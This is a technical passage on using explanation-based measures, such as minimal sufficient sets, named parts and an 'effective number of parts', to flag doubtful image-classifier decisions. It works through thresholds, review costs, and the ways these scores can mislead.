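Kelly and colleagues propose comparing the size of a decision's minimal sufficient set with the sizes for the same network's earlier right and wrong decisions. They did not test this check, and their averages suggest that it would often fail. For one large Vision Transformer, the sets averaged 15.4% of the image when the answer was right and 17.0% when it was wrong. The gap was wider for one ConvNeXt V2 model, whose sets averaged 7.5% for right answers and 12.2% for wrong ones. The direction of the difference also varies between studies, as described earlier.

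In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether the size of a stricter kind of set differs between right and wrong answers. For each set, a verification program proves that small changes to the other pixels cannot alter the answer. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the sets averaged 177 of 784 pixels for right answers and 399 for wrong ones.

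The team then collected 500 right and 500 wrong answers and trained a simple classifier to use the set size and the network's confidence to tell them apart. It was correct on 82% of held-out cases for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Errors are much rarer in use. Suppose a network is right on 940 of 1,000 inputs, and the check accepts 82% of right answers and rejects 82% of wrong ones. It would accept 782 answers, 11 of them wrong, so the error rate would fall from 6% across all answers to 1.4% among those accepted. It would also reject 169 right answers to catch 49 wrong ones.

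A large set in this test means that many pixels must stay fixed to guarantee the answer, so the test measures how fragile a decision is more than how many cues support it. It is also slow. The team's faster search averaged 28 seconds per image for the smallest network and about six minutes for the slowest, and all the networks were tiny by current standards.

### Naming the parts

The size of a set doesn't show whether it contains a bill or a patch of water. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, give names to the contents:

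1. People label parts such as the head, wings, beak and background in a sample of images.
2. A program divides each new image into segments, finds a similar labelled image and copies the part names across by matching the two images' features.
3. The beam search described earlier finds small sufficient sets of segments.
4. The program replaces the segments with their names, giving a set such as "head, wing and beak".

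Rathore and Tadepalli use these sets to summarize how a network recognizes a whole class, but a system could also compute them for one decision. It might accept an identification based on "head and wing" and send one based on "background and tail" to a person. Rathore and Tadepalli leave out the background as uninformative when they describe how parts are arranged, but it would be one of the most useful names to keep when checking for shortcuts.

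The copied names were right for 84% of segments on average. If labelling errors are independent, all three names in a three-segment set are right only about 60% of the time.

A correct name can still mislead if the network mixes information between parts. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) examines this leakage, which can put evidence from the bill into the features computed for the wing. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compares an ordinary Transformer, which lets information pass between parts, with one that processes each part separately. In 1,040 edits, the experimenters replaced one part of a bird with the same part from a bird of the runner-up class. The explanation correctly predicted the network's new decision every time for the Transformer that kept parts separate, and 84.4% of the time for the ordinary one.

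### An effective number of parts

There is no standard, tested measure of coverage for single decisions. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) defines "global coverage" as the share of positive attribution that falls on the object's labelled parts, so identifying a bird by its bill alone would score 100%. *TriGuard* (2025) uses entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, to measure how widely attribution is spread, where pᵢ is input i's share of the attribution. It suggests that concentrated attribution may be easier to interpret, but in a coverage check it would be a warning sign.

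Another candidate is the effective number of parts:

(Σ cᵢ)² / Σ cᵢ²

where cᵢ is the contribution of part i to the score. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses the same formula, called the participation ratio, to count the directions in which a network's activity varies. If n parts contribute equally, the result is n. If only one contributes, it is 1.

Suppose a network gives two photographs a score of 4 for "gull". In the first, the bill contributes 3.6 points, the wing 0.2, and the feet and tail 0.1 each. The effective number of parts is 16/13.02, or about 1.2 out of 4. In the second photograph, the same parts contribute 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, so the effective number is 16/4.40, or about 3.6 out of 4.

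| Measure | Mostly the bill | Spread over four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on the bird | 100% | 100% |
| Effective number of parts | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Entropy, converted to a number of parts | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Parts needed to reach 90% of the score | 1 | 4 |

If the contributions simply add up, hiding the bill leaves 0.4 points in the first photograph and 2.6 in the second.

When some contributions are negative, the effective number depends on how they are counted. If three parts contribute 3, 3 and −2, it is 0.7 using the net total, 2 using only positive contributions and 2.9 using absolute values. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that this choice matters greatly in language models, where large contributions cancel out. A quarter of a model's components made up 90% of the total when the researchers counted only positive contributions, but it took half when they used absolute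 values. A developer therefore has to choose the counting rule before setting a threshold.

### Choosing a threshold and paying for it

The developer computes the effective number for held-out photographs with known answers, then tries several minimum values for it. The held-out set must include birds on mismatched backgrounds, or the errors that matter most won't show up. The following invented figures are for 1,000 photographs, 900 of which the network classifies correctly.

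| Minimum effective number | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 60 |
| 2.0 | 750 | 30 | 4.0% | 180 |
| 2.5 | 532 | 12 | 2.3% | 380 |
| 3.0 | 254 | 4 | 1.6% | 650 |

A developer who can tolerate an error rate of 5% might set the minimum at 2.0. A person would then review 250 photographs, 180 of which the network had already classified correctly. Raising the minimum to 2.5 would prevent 18 more errors but add 218 reviews, so it makes sense only if preventing one error is worth more than about 12 reviews. The estimated error rate of 4.0% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate could exceed 5%. The developer should check the estimate on photographs that were not used to choose the minimum.

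The threshold may instead depend on how many reviewers are available. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, suggest setting it to produce a rejection rate that users can handle. If people can review only 100 of these photographs, the threshold has to be 1.5.

The check also has to outperform confidence when both accept the same number of answers, since confidence needs no extra computation. Stradiotti and colleagues provide some evidence that explanations contain information that confidence doesn't. They trained a program to reject predictions with poor explanations and tested it on predictions of whether football shots would score. People had rated the explanations for these predictions. The program's AUC for separating good explanations from poor ones was 0.64, compared with 0.46 for confidence, where 0.5 is chance. But the ratings measured whether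 people found an explanation satisfactory, so the result doesn't show that the program would catch more wrong predictions than confidence does.

### Relevant and irrelevant evidence

The effective number measures how widely the evidence is spread but not whether it is relevant. *Beyond Accuracy*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, introduces the Justification Deficit, which measures how much a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. On two benchmarks with known causal structure, high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit.

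Outside such benchmarks, someone has to judge which cues are irrelevant. The deficit also describes a model's confident predictions in general, so it has to be adapted to check a single photograph. For example, a system could replace the lake with a neutral background and send the case to a person if the confidence in "gull" falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The system would also need to control for the effect of the masking itself.

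*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to check single decisions without a list of irrelevant cues. The method works on classifiers that take an image and a text together. A program edits both until the answer changes, then restores each separately. Suppose the score for the original answer is −2 with both edited, 3 with only the image restored, −1 with only the text restored, and 4 for the original input. The image then contributes 5 points, the text contributes 1, and their combination adds nothing. The program compares these contributions with those for 100 or 200 reference inputs and flags the decision if they are unusual.

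The team planted shortcuts in a small share of the inputs, such as a hospital marker in 6% of chest X-rays. At a threshold of 0.10, which roughly marks the most unusual tenth of the reference inputs, the system flagged every decision based on an image shortcut and 74% of those based on a text shortcut, with no false alarms. But each test group had at most 15 inputs, and each explanation took 45 to 71 seconds.

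Hasić and colleagues warn that a common shortcut may look typical. In a dataset like Waterbirds, most decisions could rely on the background, so this kind of check might flag the few that used the bird.

### When the score misleads

A score can count correlated cues as if they were separate. If four parts contribute equally, the effective number is 4, even if they tend to be wrong together. A standard statistical correction for n equally weighted cues whose errors have a correlation of r is

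n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, the four parts provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent parts. How someone divides the object also matters, since labelling the upper and lower bill as two parts can double the count without adding evidence.

Correlation also makes the contributions unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, studied models built from a sequence of decision trees. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the attribution concentrates on whichever one the early trees use, and retraining can move it to the other. Averaging over independently trained models makes the attribution more stable, but it can overstate how many parts any one model uses. If one model gives two parts 4 and 0 points and another gives them 0 and 4, the average is 2 and 2, so the effective number is 2 although each model uses only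 one part. The average is appropriate if the system decides by averaging the models' scores.

Spurious cues can produce high coverage too. If the water, reeds, sand and sky contribute 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 points to "gull", the effective number is again 3.6 of 4. To avoid this, a system can count only the parts of the bird and report the background's contribution separately.

A decision with low coverage can still be sound. If a branch hides everything except a gull's bill, the effective number can't exceed 1. The system should therefore compare the effective number with the number of visible parts, which requires a reliable part detector. Whether one part is enough depends on the task. The bird counter described earlier can rely on the bill alone because only gulls and crows visit its feeding station, while a general bird classifier may need another photograph.

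Redundancy can hide cues that the network would use if others were missing. The earlier classifier needs only one of the bill, the wing and the feet, so masking any one of them may not change the score. All the measured contributions are then 0, and the effective number is undefined. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reports this problem in a search of very large images. When a network needed only one copy of a target, the search found one of two copies in one image and one of four in another. Masking parts in combination reveals such alternatives, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 16 for four parts to over a million for 20.

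Training a network to score well can make the score less informative. A developer might add a penalty for a low effective number, and the network could reduce the penalty by spreading information about the bill across the features for the wing, feet and tail. All four features would then contribute, but covering the bill in the image would still remove most of the evidence. *GCE-MIL* (2026) adds a coverage objective to classifiers for tissue slides. It also defines separate tests of whether the selected evidence is enough for the prediction and whether removing it changes the prediction.

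Such tests are necessary because training on explanations doesn't reliably change what a network uses. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares several such training objectives on images in which the experimenters controlled the object and the shortcut separately. Augmenting the training data using the marked evidence shifted reliance towards the object most consistently. Other objectives had smaller or less regular effects, and one sometimes reduced the use of both the object and the shortcut. A developer who trains for coverage should therefore mask real parts in held-out photographs, check whether the decisions stay the same, and keep that test out of the training objective.
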